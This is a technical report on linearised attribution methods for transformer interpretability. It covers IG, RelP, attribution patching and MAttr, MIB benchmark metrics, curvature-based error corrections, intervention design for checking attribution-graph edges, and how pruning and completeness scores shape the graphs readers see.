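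The main comparison used the other sentence of each pair as the baseline, but the frozen gate's implicit baseline is zero. If a neuron's input is −2 in one sentence and −1 in the other, SiLU's output differs by +0.031, but the frozen gate gives a difference of −0.119. Arora and colleagues repeated the comparison with a zero baseline and no paired sentences, and RelP again needed fewer neurons than IG. So the mismatch doesn't seem to change which method needs fewer neurons when rankings are averaged over hundreds of sentences, but a graph of a single prompt has no such averaging.

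### Saturation and the path of integration

IG can recover influence that the local derivative misses where a function is flat. If a function equals its input up to 1 and stays at 1 after that, its local derivative at 3 is zero, but its average slope from 0 to 3 is one third. Multiplying that slope by 3 gives the correct total of 1. With a baseline of 2, the whole path is flat, so IG also gives zero. This is correct for the change from 2 to 3 but does not explain why the output is high.

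IG was designed for a model's inputs, and researchers have adapted it to internal units in several ways. Michael Hanna, Sandro Pezzelle and Yonatan Belinkov introduced EAP-IG, a version for edges, in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024). EAP-IG moves the input embeddings in steps along a straight line from one prompt to the other, averages the gradient at the receiving component over those steps, and multiplies the average by the total change in the sending component's output. Marks and colleagues instead left the prompt unchanged and moved the internal unit itself between its two values. Arora and colleagues compared this variant with RelP.

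EAP-IG's shortcut can give the wrong answer if a unit changes unevenly along the path. Suppose a unit stays at 0 for the first half of the path and then rises steadily to 1, and the output equals the unit's value up to 0.5 and stays at 0.5 after that. The output changes by 0.5. Its gradient with respect to the unit is 1 for the first three quarters of the path and 0 for the rest, so EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient, 0.75, by the unit's total change, 1, and gives 0.75. Conductance, a related method, multiplies the gradient at each step by the unit's change in that step, and correctly gives 0.5.

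In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) call the shortcut mathematically incorrect but report that the two formulas agree closely on benchmark tasks. The activations of real transformers apparently change fairly evenly along these paths.

Most steps on a straight path can also fall in saturated regions, where the gradient is nearly zero. *EAP-GP* (2025) lets the path bend to try to avoid these regions, choosing each step from the difference between the gradients on the two prompts. Changing the path generally changes how the total is divided among the inputs, so the attributions depend on the choice of path as well as the baseline. Methods based on second derivatives would instead estimate how the slope changes, which takes more compute.

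### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) compares these methods on tasks that include completing names, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions, with models from GPT-2 Small to Llama 3.1 8B. A method ranks the edges between a model's attention heads and MLP layers. The benchmark keeps a proportion k of them, replaces the rest with values from another prompt, and records the faithfulness F(k), which is 1 if the circuit prefers the right answer as strongly as the full model does. It then summarises the results for all sizes in two ways:

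CPR = ∫ F(k) dk (higher is better)

CMD = ∫ |1 − F(k)| dk (lower is better)

Arora and colleagues tested RelP on Llama 3.1 8B, and describe it as the best-performing method on the benchmark. Their own figures are less clear-cut:

| Method | Average CMD |
|---|---|
| RelP | 0.08 |
| Edge attribution patching, ordinary gradient | 0.08 |
| EAP-IG | 0.10 |
| IG on activations | 0.16 |
| Random order | 0.74 |

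RelP did better than the ordinary gradient on arithmetic and the harder set of science questions, but worse on the easier set and another multiple-choice task. Arora and colleagues report only the best of several RelP variants, which favours RelP a little. The difference between the two methods was small, plausibly because edges between whole layers combine the effects of thousands of neurons, so errors for single neurons can average out.

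The ordinary gradient does much worse on CPR, the metric on which Edin and colleagues found GIM far ahead. A CPR above 1, such as GIM's 2.13, means the circuits' outputs favour the right answer more strongly than the full model's do, on average over circuit sizes. This can happen when a method leaves out components that reduce support for the right answer. CPR rewards this exaggeration while CMD penalises it, which probably partly explains why GIM's lead disappears on CMD.

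*Matryoshka Attribution* criticises CPR on these grounds, and also for giving most of its weight to large circuits. Even a random ordering of edges scores about 0.25, only because faithfulness must rise from 0 to 1 between half the edges and all of them. The paper adds a metric called compactness, which measures how often a circuit still ranks the right answer above the alternative and gives more weight to small circuits.

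MAttr, the paper's own method, doesn't replace the nonlinearity with a linear rule. It gives each component a score. In each training step, the program picks a circuit size at random, keeps the highest-scoring components mostly intact, and blends the others with their values on the other prompt. It then adjusts the scores by gradient descent so that the model still gives the original answer. In the simplest form of MAttr, the first training step is equivalent, on average, to a weighted version of IG, but later steps differ from it.

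MAttr ranked first on the benchmark's public leaderboard with a score of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. If that score is CPR, the paper's main metric, MAttr's circuits favour the right answer several times more strongly than the full models do. MAttr is much closer to IG on compactness, slightly ahead or slightly behind depending on the units.

However, MAttr can't supply the edge weights of an attribution graph. It learns one ranking for a whole dataset, and adding the same number to every score leaves that ranking unchanged, so the scores can't add up to a unit's activation on a particular prompt.

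### Which rule makes the difference?

Several methods that beat the ordinary gradient share some rules but not others. The table includes AttnLRP, which Reduan Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2024.

| Method | Normalisation | SiLU or GELU | Gate product | Attention pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | Ordinary gradient | Ordinary gradient | Ordinary gradient | Ordinary gradient |
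| RelP, original tests | Frozen | Frozen gate | Halved | Ordinary gradient |
| RelP, neuron tests | Frozen | Frozen gate | Halved | Frozen |
| AttnLRP | Frozen | Frozen gate | Halved | Softmax gradient, products halved |
| GIM | Frozen | Ordinary gradient | Halved | Higher temperature, products halved |

Every row below the first changes at least two things, so a better score can't be credited to one rule. The evidence about freezing the gate is mixed. In GPT-2, RelP changed only the treatment of normalisation and GELU. Attribution patching was no more accurate in GPT-2 models retrained without LayerNorm, so the frozen GELU gate may account for much of RelP's gain. This is only a hint, because retraining a model is different from freezing a gradient. But GIM did well on the benchmark with the ordinary SiLU derivative, so a good circuit score doesn't require freezing the gate.

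The half rule has more direct support. Edin and colleagues removed it from GIM in 30 combinations of model and dataset, and the score fell in all 30. Unfreezing normalisation lowered the score in 22. However, these tests scored input tokens, and they removed the halving from the attention products and the MLP gate together, so they don't show how much the MLP part contributes.

How a method treats MLPs seems to matter. *Matryoshka Attribution* compared how MAttr and other methods rank whole components. The weaker gradient methods ranked MLP layers differently from MAttr but ranked attention heads similarly, whereas AttnLRP, direct patching and a variant of IG mostly matched MAttr's rankings. AttnLRP freezes the gate and the IG variant averages ordinary derivatives, so different treatments can produce similar rankings.

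Good rankings provide little information about individual edges. The ablations test whether a circuit keeps the right components, and even the benchmark's edges connect whole heads and layers. CMD also does not account for the signs of the scores. If two otherwise identical edges scored +0.119 and −0.091, as with the SiLU neuron at x = −2, they would probably get similar ranks, and a circuit could include both. An attribution graph would show one as promotion and the other as suppression.

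## How well linearised scores predict interventions

A score computed from a gradient predicts the effect of changing a unit. Stable rankings, such as those Yao and colleagues found for neurons, do not show whether the size of the predicted effect is accurate.

### An early warning

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) reported evidence of this problem in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*. They applied attribution patching to the connections between attention heads and MLP layers to recover circuits that earlier studies had worked out by hand. On two of three tasks it did better than ACDC, a search method that tests connections by real activation patching. Because attribution patching only approximates activation patching, they checked whether it had done better because the approximation was very accurate.

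Attribution patching scores predicted activation patching scores poorly on a task in which a small model completes Python docstrings, with an R² of 0.27. The line of best fit had a slope of 0.531, which Syed and colleagues took to mean that attribution patching overstates effects about twofold. But scatter alone could produce that slope. An R² of 0.27 corresponds to a correlation of 0.52, and two equally spread sets of scores with that correlation have a slope of 0.52 even if neither set is systematically larger.

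The evidence of overestimation is better for a few outliers. As one connection's activation was moved gradually from its original value to its replacement, the model's preference for the right answer changed less and less, so a straight line with the initial slope overshot the true effect. The other outliers behaved the same way. The docstring model has four layers and no MLPs, so the figure of 0.27 may not carry over to ordinary language models, but it shows that large errors can arise without any MLP nonlinearity.

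### A formula for the error

Zhang and Wang describe this bending with a Taylor expansion. Let a be a unit's activation, δ the change an experimenter makes to it, and M the output score, such as the log-probability of the right token. The true effect Δ and the attribution patching estimate Δ̂ are

Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a)

Δ̂ = ∇M · δ,

where ∇M is the gradient of M with respect to a. The error is then

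Δ − Δ̂ = ½ δᵀHδ + Φ.

H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of M with respect to a, so δᵀHδ measures how quickly the slope changes in the direction of the intervention. Φ contains the higher-order terms. If M is smooth enough, Φ shrinks with the cube of the size of δ.

Dividing the second-order term by the estimate gives the reliability score:

R̃ = |δᵀHδ| / (2|Δ̂|).

An R̃ near 0 means that the neglected curvature is small compared with the estimate, while an R̃ near 1 means that the curvature could cancel or double the estimate. Computing R̃ doesn't require the true effect, so researchers can use it to identify doubtful estimates before running an intervention.

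Adding the same term gives a corrected estimate, Δ̂ + ½ δᵀHδ. H is far too large to compute in full, but Hδ needs only one more backward pass, which differentiates the number ∇M · δ. On the models Zhang and Wang timed, this Hessian-vector product (HVP) correction took nearly three times as long as attribution patching alone.

Take M(a) = 1/(1 + a) at a = 0, which behaves like a fixed signal divided by a denominator that a enlarges.

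| Change δ | True effect | Gradient estimate | Corrected estimate | R̃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.09 | −0.10 | −0.09 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | −0.33 | −0.50 | −0.25 | 0.5 |
| 2 | −0.67 | −2.00 | +2.00 | 2.0 |

The correction improves the estimates for small changes, but for the largest change it overshoots and gives the wrong sign. Zhang and Wang therefore also split δ into K equal steps and apply the correction at each step. With five steps, the estimate in the last row becomes −0.60. The bound on the remaining error falls with K².

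The score fails in two cases. First, if M is the KL divergence between the modified and the original model's outputs, it is at its minimum when nothing has changed, so every gradient is zero and R̃ is undefined. Syed and colleagues avoided that metric for this reason. The second case matters more for transcoder graphs because it arises from ReLUs, which have a kink but no curvature on either side of it. In the three-unit example used earlier to compare direct and total effects, the unrestricted gradient predicted that removing s would raise t by 0.2, but t fell by 0.2. The second derivative there is zero, so R̃ is also zero, which would indicate that an estimate with the wrong sign is perfectly reliable.

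### How large the errors are

Zhang and Wang tested seven models, from GPT-2 Small to Gemma-2-9B. The tasks were completing names ("Alice and Bob went to the store"), recalling facts, and continuing a range of years with a later year. They replaced activations with values from a prompt with the names swapped or, in the other two tasks, from a prompt with one random token. The median errors for Pythia-410M show how much depends on where the change occurs:

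| Unit changed | Attribution patching | With HVP correction |
|---|---|---|
| Attention head output | 4.1% | 1.1% |
| Neuron, before its activation function | 35.2% | 11.7% |
| Neuron, after its activation function | 4.3% | 4.0% |
| Whole residual stream | 45.4% | 13.6% |

For attention heads in three other models, the median error was between 5.1% and 7.4%, and the correction lowered it to between 0.5% and 1.3%. So the estimates are fairly good for a typical head, but they are worse for the heads that matter most. The next table gives the average error for the five heads with the largest true effects, as a share of the range of true effects.

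| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |

In Pythia-410M, a single correction overshoots, as in the last row of the 1/(1 + a) example. On the factual prompts, even five steps leave most of the error. Integrated gradients along the path of a single head should recover the true effect with enough steps, but ten steps left an error of 40.6% in Gemma-2-2B, almost the same as the five-step correction. Since both methods follow the curve and their estimates agree with each other but not with the measured effects, the remaining error may come from how the estimates and the true effects were computed rather than from curvature.

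In GPT-2, attribution patching underestimates the effect of a head that detects repeated names so much that many circuits would omit it. The head's true effect is 0.765, the seventh largest, but attribution patching estimates it at 0.174 and ranks the head 27th. The correction raises the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. The head's reliability score of 1.32 would have flagged the original estimate as unreliable.

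The score is more useful for screening units for large errors than for establishing that a particular unit has one. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89% of the units whose error exceeded 50%, but it also flagged 40% of all units, and only 36% of the flagged units had an error that large.

### Is the curvature local or downstream?

Zhang and Wang claim that most of the error comes from how later parts of the network respond. For attention heads, this is true by construction. They change a head's output, after the softmax, so any nonlinearity must come later.

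For neurons, the second derivative of M with respect to a neuron's input z depends on the whole network, while f″(z) is the curvature of the activation function alone. Across three model families, the first was 2 to 66 times larger than the second, and the correlation between them was 0.04. A correction based on f″(z) produced errors above 750%, which is worse than no correction.

This comparison seems to leave out a factor. By the chain rule,

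d²M/dz² = M′ · f″(z) + M″ · f′(z)²,

where M′ and M″ are the derivatives of M with respect to the neuron's output. The local contribution is M′ · f″(z), but the formula that Zhang and Wang give for the local correction uses f″(z) without M′. Neurons differ greatly in how strongly they affect the output, so the correlation could be near zero even if local curvature caused much of the error.

In Pythia-410M, the median error is 35.2% for neuron inputs and 4.3% for neuron outputs. Changing a neuron's input from z to z′ has exactly the same effect as changing its output from f(z) to f(z′), so the two estimates differ only in whether the gradient passes through the activation function. This suggests that most of the error for neuron inputs comes from the neuron's own activation function, unless the sampled neurons differed a lot. In a graph whose sources are head outputs, neuron outputs or transcoder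 features, the source's own nonlinearity has already been applied, so the error comes from downstream curvature.

### From units to sparse features

Nearly all these measurements concern the total effect of a head or neuron on the model's output. Zhang and Wang also ran a small test on sparse autoencoder features, using about 2,500 in each of two layers of GPT-2 Small. Attribution patching was almost exact even before the correction, and its scores had correlations of at least 0.9996 with the true effects. The correction reduced the remaining error by more than 80%.

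A single feature is a small part of the residual stream, which helps explain the contrast with 0.27. As δ shrinks, the curvature term shrinks faster than the linear term. This advantage disappears when an experimenter changes many features at once. If ten features have equal effects in the same direction, each with an R̃ of 0.02, changing all ten multiplies the linear term by 10 and the curvature term by 100, so R̃ rises to 0.2.

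This test still measures effects on the output, so it doesn't show whether the edge from one sparse feature to another has the right weight. Zhang and Wang also scored connections between whole heads and MLP layers, and their multi-step method beat two gradient methods in five of six settings on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. Those scores also concern each connection's effect on the output.

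### Measuring some errors to correct the rest

*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) introduces Guided-AP, which corrects attribution patching estimates without second derivatives. The method relies on the observation that many units' errors have the same sign on a given prompt. It measures a small sample of units by activation patching, takes the median error and adds it to the estimates for all unmeasured units. It uses its remaining measurements on the units with the largest estimates.

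For example, if the sample errors are 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.90, the median shifts the other estimates by 0.02, while the mean would shift them by about 0.2. The sample also has to be representative. When Zhang and colleagues instead used the median error of the units with the largest estimates, the final error rose in eight of nine settings.

In Gemma-2-9B, which has 14,336 neurons per layer, Guided-AP with 256 exact measurements had 17% to 26% lower average error than a method that used the same computing time to measure only the neurons with the largest estimates. A second version learns each attention head's typical error from earlier prompts and uses it to correct the head's estimated average effect over many new prompts. This reduced the error of those averages by 75% to 79% on factual prompts in two Qwen models, but increased it by 52% on name completion in Qwen2.5-7B, probably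 because the measured heads and prompts were not representative.

An attribution graph usually covers one prompt, so the single-prompt version is more relevant here. Adding the same number to every unmeasured estimate makes their sizes more accurate but leaves their order unchanged. It would also be awkward for edges, because adding 0.01 to each of 1,000 incoming edges raises their sum by 10, so it would no longer match the target's pre-activation. Zhang and colleagues leave tests on sparse features to future work.

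### Perturbing the local replacement model

Ameisen and colleagues tested influence between features on 20 prompts. They switched off each feature in the graph, one at a time, and measured how much each downstream feature changed relative to its original activation. These changes had a Spearman rank correlation of 0.72 with the graph's influence scores, which add up the strengths of all paths between two features.

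This is good evidence that the graph identifies which pairs of features interact strongly. It isn't evidence that the graph gets the signs right, because both quantities were absolute values, and it is only weak evidence about sizes, because a rank correlation ignores scale. In a related test, influence scores predicted a feature's effect on the model's output better than its direct edge to the output did, and both did better than the feature's activation. Indirect paths therefore help predict a feature's effect.

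Their comparison of the local replacement model with the original, mentioned earlier in connection with frozen denominators, tests the replacement model as a whole. For each model, they subtracted the unperturbed activations from the perturbed ones. One layer after the perturbation, the two resulting vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4.

These two figures are consistent. If two vectors have equal length and a cosine of 0.8, the squared length of their difference is 2 − 2 · 0.8 = 0.4 times the squared length of either. So after one layer, the mismatch in direction could account for the whole error, with the sizes of the changes about right on average.

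The predicted and actual sizes of a change also diverge further downstream. If the prediction overestimated the change by a further 20% at each layer, it would be about six times too large after ten layers, even if its direction were exactly right. Ameisen and colleagues report that their predictions are reasonably good a few layers after a perturbation but much worse many layers later. A path of two edges between nearby layers therefore deserves more confidence than a long chain through the whole model.

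Per-layer and cross-layer transcoders gave broadly similar results for direction. Per-layer transcoders had a lower squared error after one layer, but in the largest versions their errors built up slightly faster. A graph with more, shorter steps is therefore not clearly more faithful by this measure.

### Constrained and iterative patching

A cross-layer feature writes to several layers, so switching it off requires choosing which layers to change. Constrained patching fixes the altered MLP outputs over a chosen range of layers, so only the layers after that range can respond. Iterative patching instead recomputes the features inside the range as the change moves through it.

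Suppose feature A in layer 1 has activation 2 and writes only to that layer. Feature B in layer 2 copies A, and feature C in layer 3 adds A and B, so C has activation 4. An experimenter then sets A to zero.

| Method | Range | B's activation | C's activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained | layer 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Constrained | layers 1 and 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Iterative | layers 1 and 2 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, B's activation drops to zero, but layer 2 still writes its old output, so C loses only the part that came directly from A. The wider range thus removes A's effect on C through B, which an experimenter may want to see. But when a feature writes to many layers, a narrow range changes only part of what the feature writes.

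The acronym example has the same trade-off. The "Analytics" features affect the answer mostly through features such as "say _A" and "say DAG", which are in layer 13 and later. Extending the range should therefore increase the effect up to a point before layer 13, then reduce it as the range begins to cover the features that pass the effect on.

Iterative patching keeps the knock-on effects but repeatedly converts activations into features and back, so errors can accumulate. It also uses the transcoder to calculate how B responds to A. Inside the range, it therefore tests the interaction in the replacement model, although the question is usually whether the original model behaves that way. Ameisen and colleagues prefer constrained patching for checking edges.

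### A test that can hardly fail

Interventions with frozen attention confirm direct edges almost automatically, because they repeat the multiplication that produced the edge weight. In constrained patching, the experimenter subtracts the source's decoder vector from the residual stream, the frozen heads carry the change forward, and the result is multiplied by the target's encoder vector. According to Ameisen and colleagues, agreement is certain if the patching range ends at the target's own layer. Some disagreement is still possible if the model recomputes its normalisation denominators during the test, but a direct edge that fails badly most likely reflects that rescaling or a programming error.

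Suppose a graph shows A exciting B, B exciting C, and C promoting a token. Suppressing A will lower B almost regardless of whether the graph is right about the model. But the later effects on C and the token depend on how the original model's MLPs respond, which can differ from what the graph implies.

The same concern applies to the correlation of 0.72. Those ablations covered the feature's own layer and the next two, and the targets included all downstream features. Agreement was almost guaranteed for targets within those three layers, so a correlation computed only on more distant targets would be a stricter test.

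An experiment's design is also less likely to guarantee a prediction about what will stay the same. In the graph for "36+59=" in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one path computes the last digit and another the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing the features for a final 6 disabled the first path and left the second mostly intact, and the model answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed the same, as expected from the graph. The new last digit is what 9 + 9 would give, but Ameisen and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from this, because suppressing the features for a final 9 gave 91, not the 92 expected by the same logic.

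Their case studies generally used a more lenient test than this. They usually changed groups of features together and checked only the direction of the effect. In the acronym study, they also chose the range of layers where intervening on each group suppressed the answer most, so a mechanism that matters at any depth has a good chance of appearing confirmed.

### Matching the intervention to the claim

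Claims about a direct edge, a total effect and an effect through attention need different experiments. Adding an attention head to the three-unit example lets it include all three. As before, s = 2 raises t directly by 1.0 and lowers it through the neuron m. The head gives a weight of 0.8 to a position with value 3 and the rest to a position with value 0, so it contributes 0.8 × 3 = 2.4, and t is 0.2 + 2.4 = 2.6. Without s, the weight of 0.8 would fall to 0.5.

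| Claim about s | Held fixed when s is removed | Fall in t |
|---|---|---|
| Direct edge | m and the attention pattern | 1.0 |
| Total effect, given where the head attends | the attention pattern | 0.2 |
| Total effect, including attention | nothing | 1.1 |

The effect through attention is the difference between the last two rows, 0.9, which here consists only of the head's lost output, (0.8 − 0.5) · 3. In a real model, this difference also includes interactions between attention and later MLPs. Kamath and colleagues' experiments isolate the effect through attention better because they changed only a head's key or query input, not the content it copies.

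An experimenter who ran only the last test might conclude from the 1.1 fall in t that the direct edge of 1.0 was nearly right. The agreement is accidental, because the edge leaves out two influences that nearly cancel, −0.8 through m and +0.9 through attention. For the same reason, the last test could make a correct edge look wrong. If the head's weight did not depend on s, t would fall by only 0.2, and the direct edge would still be 1.0.

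### When the prediction fails

Even a well-matched experiment can find a smaller effect than a correct edge predicts, because other components may compensate. Suppose s has activation 1 and adds 1.0 to t, and a backup feature ReLU(0.9 − s) writes to t with weight 1. While s is active, the backup is off and has no node in the graph. Removing s switches the backup on, which adds 0.9 to t, so t falls by only 0.1. Holding the backup at zero would restore the full effect of 1.0. Ameisen and colleagues mention that this kind of self-correction by initially inactive components could cause their ablations to miss a real influence. Self-repair through normalisation can also hide an effect, even without a backup feature.

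The size of the perturbation matters too. Ameisen and colleagues often had to push features to negative multiples of their activation before the output changed noticeably. Suppressing the single "say _A" feature at −1 times its activation barely affected the acronym, but suppressing it at −5 times had a noticeable effect. They suspect that their interventions capture only part of each mechanism. If so, a weak response at normal strength is not strong evidence against an edge. But a response that appears only at −5 times is also weaker evidence for an edge, because the graph describes the model at the feature's actual activation.

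Making the change very small removes the error from curvature, but the measured slope can still differ from the linearised score, because it approaches the ordinary gradient through whatever the experimenter left free to respond. In the toy model at the start of the report, the frozen edge from s to the target is +1.2, while the gradient with a free denominator is −0.06. A tiny perturbation that leaves the denominator free would give a slope very close to −0.06.

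Large changes can also push the model into states that no text produces, as Rushing and Nanda warned about ablations. A ReLU feature's activation is never negative, so setting it to −5 times its original value creates an input that neither the original model nor the transcoder was trained on. Ameisen and colleagues perturbed upstream features, random directions and features' encoder directions, and they consider the upstream-feature perturbations the most realistic. Random directions may affect parts of the residual stream that the model hardly uses, while the replacement model is most sensitive to changes along a feature's encoder direction.

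## From edge weights to the graph a reader sees

A pruning algorithm ranks edges by absolute weight to select the ones a reader will see. It can therefore hide some differences between linearisation rules and enlarge others.

### From weights to influence

Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge weight and divide it by the total for all edges into the same target:

A_ts = |A(s→t)| / Σ_k |A(k→t)|, with the sum over all sources k.

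A_ts is the share of target t's input that comes from source s. These shares form a matrix A, with a row for each target and a column for each source. Each row sums to 1, except for the rows of embeddings and error nodes, which have no inputs. The shares leave out the bias because it has no node.

Multiplying A by itself gives the strengths of all two-edge paths, where the strength of a path is the product of its shares. A³ does the same for three-edge paths. Adding up all lengths gives the influence matrix:

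B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I.

The sum is finite because edges only run forwards. B_ts can be interpreted as the probability of passing through s when walking backwards from t and choosing each edge with a probability equal to its share.

In the three-unit example from the discussion of stop-gradients, t has an edge of +1.0 from s and −0.8 from m, and m's only input is s. The shares are 0.56 for s→t, 0.44 for m→t and 1 for s→m. The influence of s on t is therefore 0.56 + 0.44 · 1 = 1. If signs are kept, the direct path contributes +1.0 and the path through m contributes −1.2, so they nearly cancel.

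### The pruning algorithm

Pruning removes nodes first and then edges.

1. Score each node by its influence on the output, which is the average of B's rows for the logits, weighted by the model's probability for each token.
2. Rank the nodes and keep the highest-scoring ones until they account for about 80% of the total score.
3. Recompute A and B for the remaining nodes, so that the shares of each target's remaining inputs add up to 1 again.
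4. Score each edge by multiplying its share by the influence of its target. If the target is a logit, use its probability instead.
5. Keep the highest-scoring edges until they account for about 98% of the total.

If implemented as written, step 1 of the published pseudocode gives every node a score of zero. With the pseudocode's indexing, its order for multiplying B by the logit weights selects only edges that start at a logit, and no such edges exist.

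With the default settings, a graph typically has about 10 times fewer nodes and 500 times fewer edges. Ameisen and colleagues call their thresholds arbitrary and say they chose them by hand. Hanna and Ameisen kept the same values in 2026. The library by Hanna and colleagues also uses these values as defaults, and it includes up to 10 logits to cover 95% of the probability.

Step 3 can make an explanation look more complete than it is. If pruning removes m from the three-unit example, the share of s→t rises from 0.56 to 1, although its weight is still +1.0 and t is still 0.2. The remaining edge's weight no longer equals the target's value.

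### How pruning enlarges a difference

Letting the gradient flow through m changes only the score for s→t, but it changes both shares:

| Edge | Direct score | Share | Unrestricted score | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s→t | +1.0 | 0.56 | −0.2 | 0.20 |
| m→t | −0.8 | 0.44 | −0.8 | 0.80 |

A simplified rule that removes every edge with a share below 0.3 would keep both edges in the first case and only m→t in the second. The actual algorithm would keep every edge in such a small graph, because the edges it keeps must account for 98% of the total score. In a graph with thousands of edges, a similar drop in share could lead the algorithm to remove the edge.

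The change also spreads upstream. The share of m→t grows by a factor of 1.8, so every path that reaches t through m becomes 1.8 times stronger. If the same thing happened at three successive steps, a path would become 5.8 times stronger. For an edge close to the cutoff, even a 1% change can determine whether it appears in the graph.

The thresholds alone can change a graph considerably. *CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) pruned the same attribution graphs with nine combinations of node and edge thresholds and measured the overlap between two pruned versions as the number of edges in both divided by the number in either. The overlap averaged 0.33 for Gemma-2-2B and 0.35 for Llama-3.2-1B. Two graphs of equal size with an overlap of 0.33 share about half their edges.

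Parekh deliberately combined strict node thresholds with loose edge thresholds and vice versa, so graphs made with more ordinary thresholds might overlap more. In a smaller test with three settings, 2.5% of edges survived all three and 73% survived only one. The settings appear to have been nested. If so, the 2.5% means only that the strictest setting kept one fortieth as many edges as the loosest.

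Removing weak edges is often harmless. In an image model, Mazur and colleagues traced a feature for reflections to one dominant source feature. Suppressing that source often removed or weakened the reflections. Suppressing two other features, which had about 1% of the dominant source's direct attribution, left all 85 test images unchanged.

### What disappears with the sign

Suppose a target has three incoming edges:

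| Weight | Share, absolute values | Share, negative weights set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| +10.0 | 0.49 | 0.95 |
| −9.9 | 0.49 | 0 |
| +0.5 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

The edges add up to 0.6. The two large edges together contribute only 0.1 but have 98% of the influence, so pruning would probably remove the edge that contributes the other 0.5. The last column shows an alternative that Ameisen and colleagues mention, setting negative weights to zero. This removes the suppression from the graph, and the +0.5 edge still has only a small share of the influence.

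One argument for absolute values is that the two large edges may come from sources that can change independently. Removing either source would then change the target by about 10, so both matter. If the sources always rise and fall together, their net effect of 0.1 is more informative. We cannot tell from one prompt's weights which case applies. Dividing by the signed total wouldn't help, because that total can be close to zero. In the example, the first edge's share would be 10/0.6, or about 17.

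Real models have a lot of cancellation. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, measured how much individual neurons and attention channels add to or subtract from the predicted token's logit. Across 18 models, the contributions against the token totalled a median of seven times the net. (The abstract instead compares them with the contributions in favour, which would make the net negative.) At that ratio, for a net of 1, the positive contributions total 8 and the negative ones 7, so the absolute values add up to 15.

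The difference is even larger for the inputs to a single neuron in Oskin's main model. About a dozen sources reach 90% of the net input, whereas reaching 90% of the absolute total takes many thousands. The smaller number is partly due to the counting method, since a few large positive contributions can reach 90% of the net before the negative ones are subtracted. Transcoder features may also cancel less than neurons do, but Oskin did not measure them.

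A program can rank edges by absolute value and still display their signs. Mazur and colleagues colour positive edges blue and negative ones red. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) also keeps the signs, and it prunes each pair of layers separately so that layers with large scores don't crowd out the others. Signs help a reader notice cancellation, but only among the edges that remain after pruning.

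An attribution graph can omit successful suppression even before pruning, because a feature that has been switched off has no node. Ameisen and colleagues compared prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin" and found that in Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for known entities suppress "can't answer" features. In a joint report by five organisations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues list how to identify important suppressive edges as an open question.

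### Completeness and replacement scores

Two scores measure how much of a graph's influence comes from error nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that goes all the way back to the input tokens:

replacement = (influence of embeddings) / (influence of embeddings + influence of error nodes).

In terms of the backward walk, this is the probability that a walk from the output ends at a token rather than at an error node. The completeness score is more lenient. For each node, it takes the share of inputs that do not come from error nodes, then averages these shares:

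completeness = Σ_t I_t · (1 − e_t) / Σ_t I_t.

Here I_t is the influence of node t on the output, e_t is the share of node t's input that comes from error nodes, and the sum covers all features and logits. In a chain of three edges where every target gets 10% of its input from an error node, completeness is 0.9 but replacement is 0.9³ ≈ 0.73.

Ameisen and colleagues give these values for transcoders with 10 million features:

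| Transcoder | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The difference in replacement scores probably comes mostly from path length. Per-layer transcoders seem to explain each step almost as well as cross-layer transcoders, but lose more overall because their paths have more steps. Raising each completeness score to the power of the average path length reported earlier gives 0.80^2.3 ≈ 0.60 and 0.78^3.7 ≈ 0.40, close to the replacement scores. The match may be partly luck, since Ameisen and colleagues show the completeness scores beside a graph of one prompt and the path lengths beside a graph of another.

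After pruning, the removed nodes count as errors. For one acronym prompt, the scores changed as follows:

| Pruning threshold | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

Going from 0.95 to 0.8 removes more than three quarters of the nodes and lowers completeness by 0.17. In the version that Lindsey and colleagues describe, the program adds a removed node's output to the error node at the same layer and position before it takes absolute values. Removing a node can therefore improve the score. For example, if the node contributes +1.0 to a target and the error node contributes −0.8, removing the node reduces the absolute error from 0.8 to 0.2.

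### Why a high score does not validate the linearisation

Both scores help detect a poor transcoder. If its weights were random, for example, error nodes would probably supply most of the influence. They do not help detect a badly chosen linearisation in the same way, because the scores depend only on the edges it produced.

An omitted attention route, for instance, has no error node. In the earlier example of a head with a frozen pattern, the marker that attracted the head's attention had an edge weight of zero. If the head copied content that comes straight from a token, the completeness and replacement scores are both 1 even though the graph omits the marker's effect. The "Aunt Sally" graph could likewise score well without explaining why the model attended to "Sally".

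Cancellation can also raise the scores. Suppose a target has edges of +1.0 and −0.8 from features and +0.2 from an error node. The error node's share of the total absolute weight is 0.2/2.0, or 10%. If a different rule added edges of +10 and −10 from two other features, the target's value would stay the same but the error node's share would fall below 1%. An error that scales every edge into a target by the same factor, such as doubling them all, leaves their shares unchanged.

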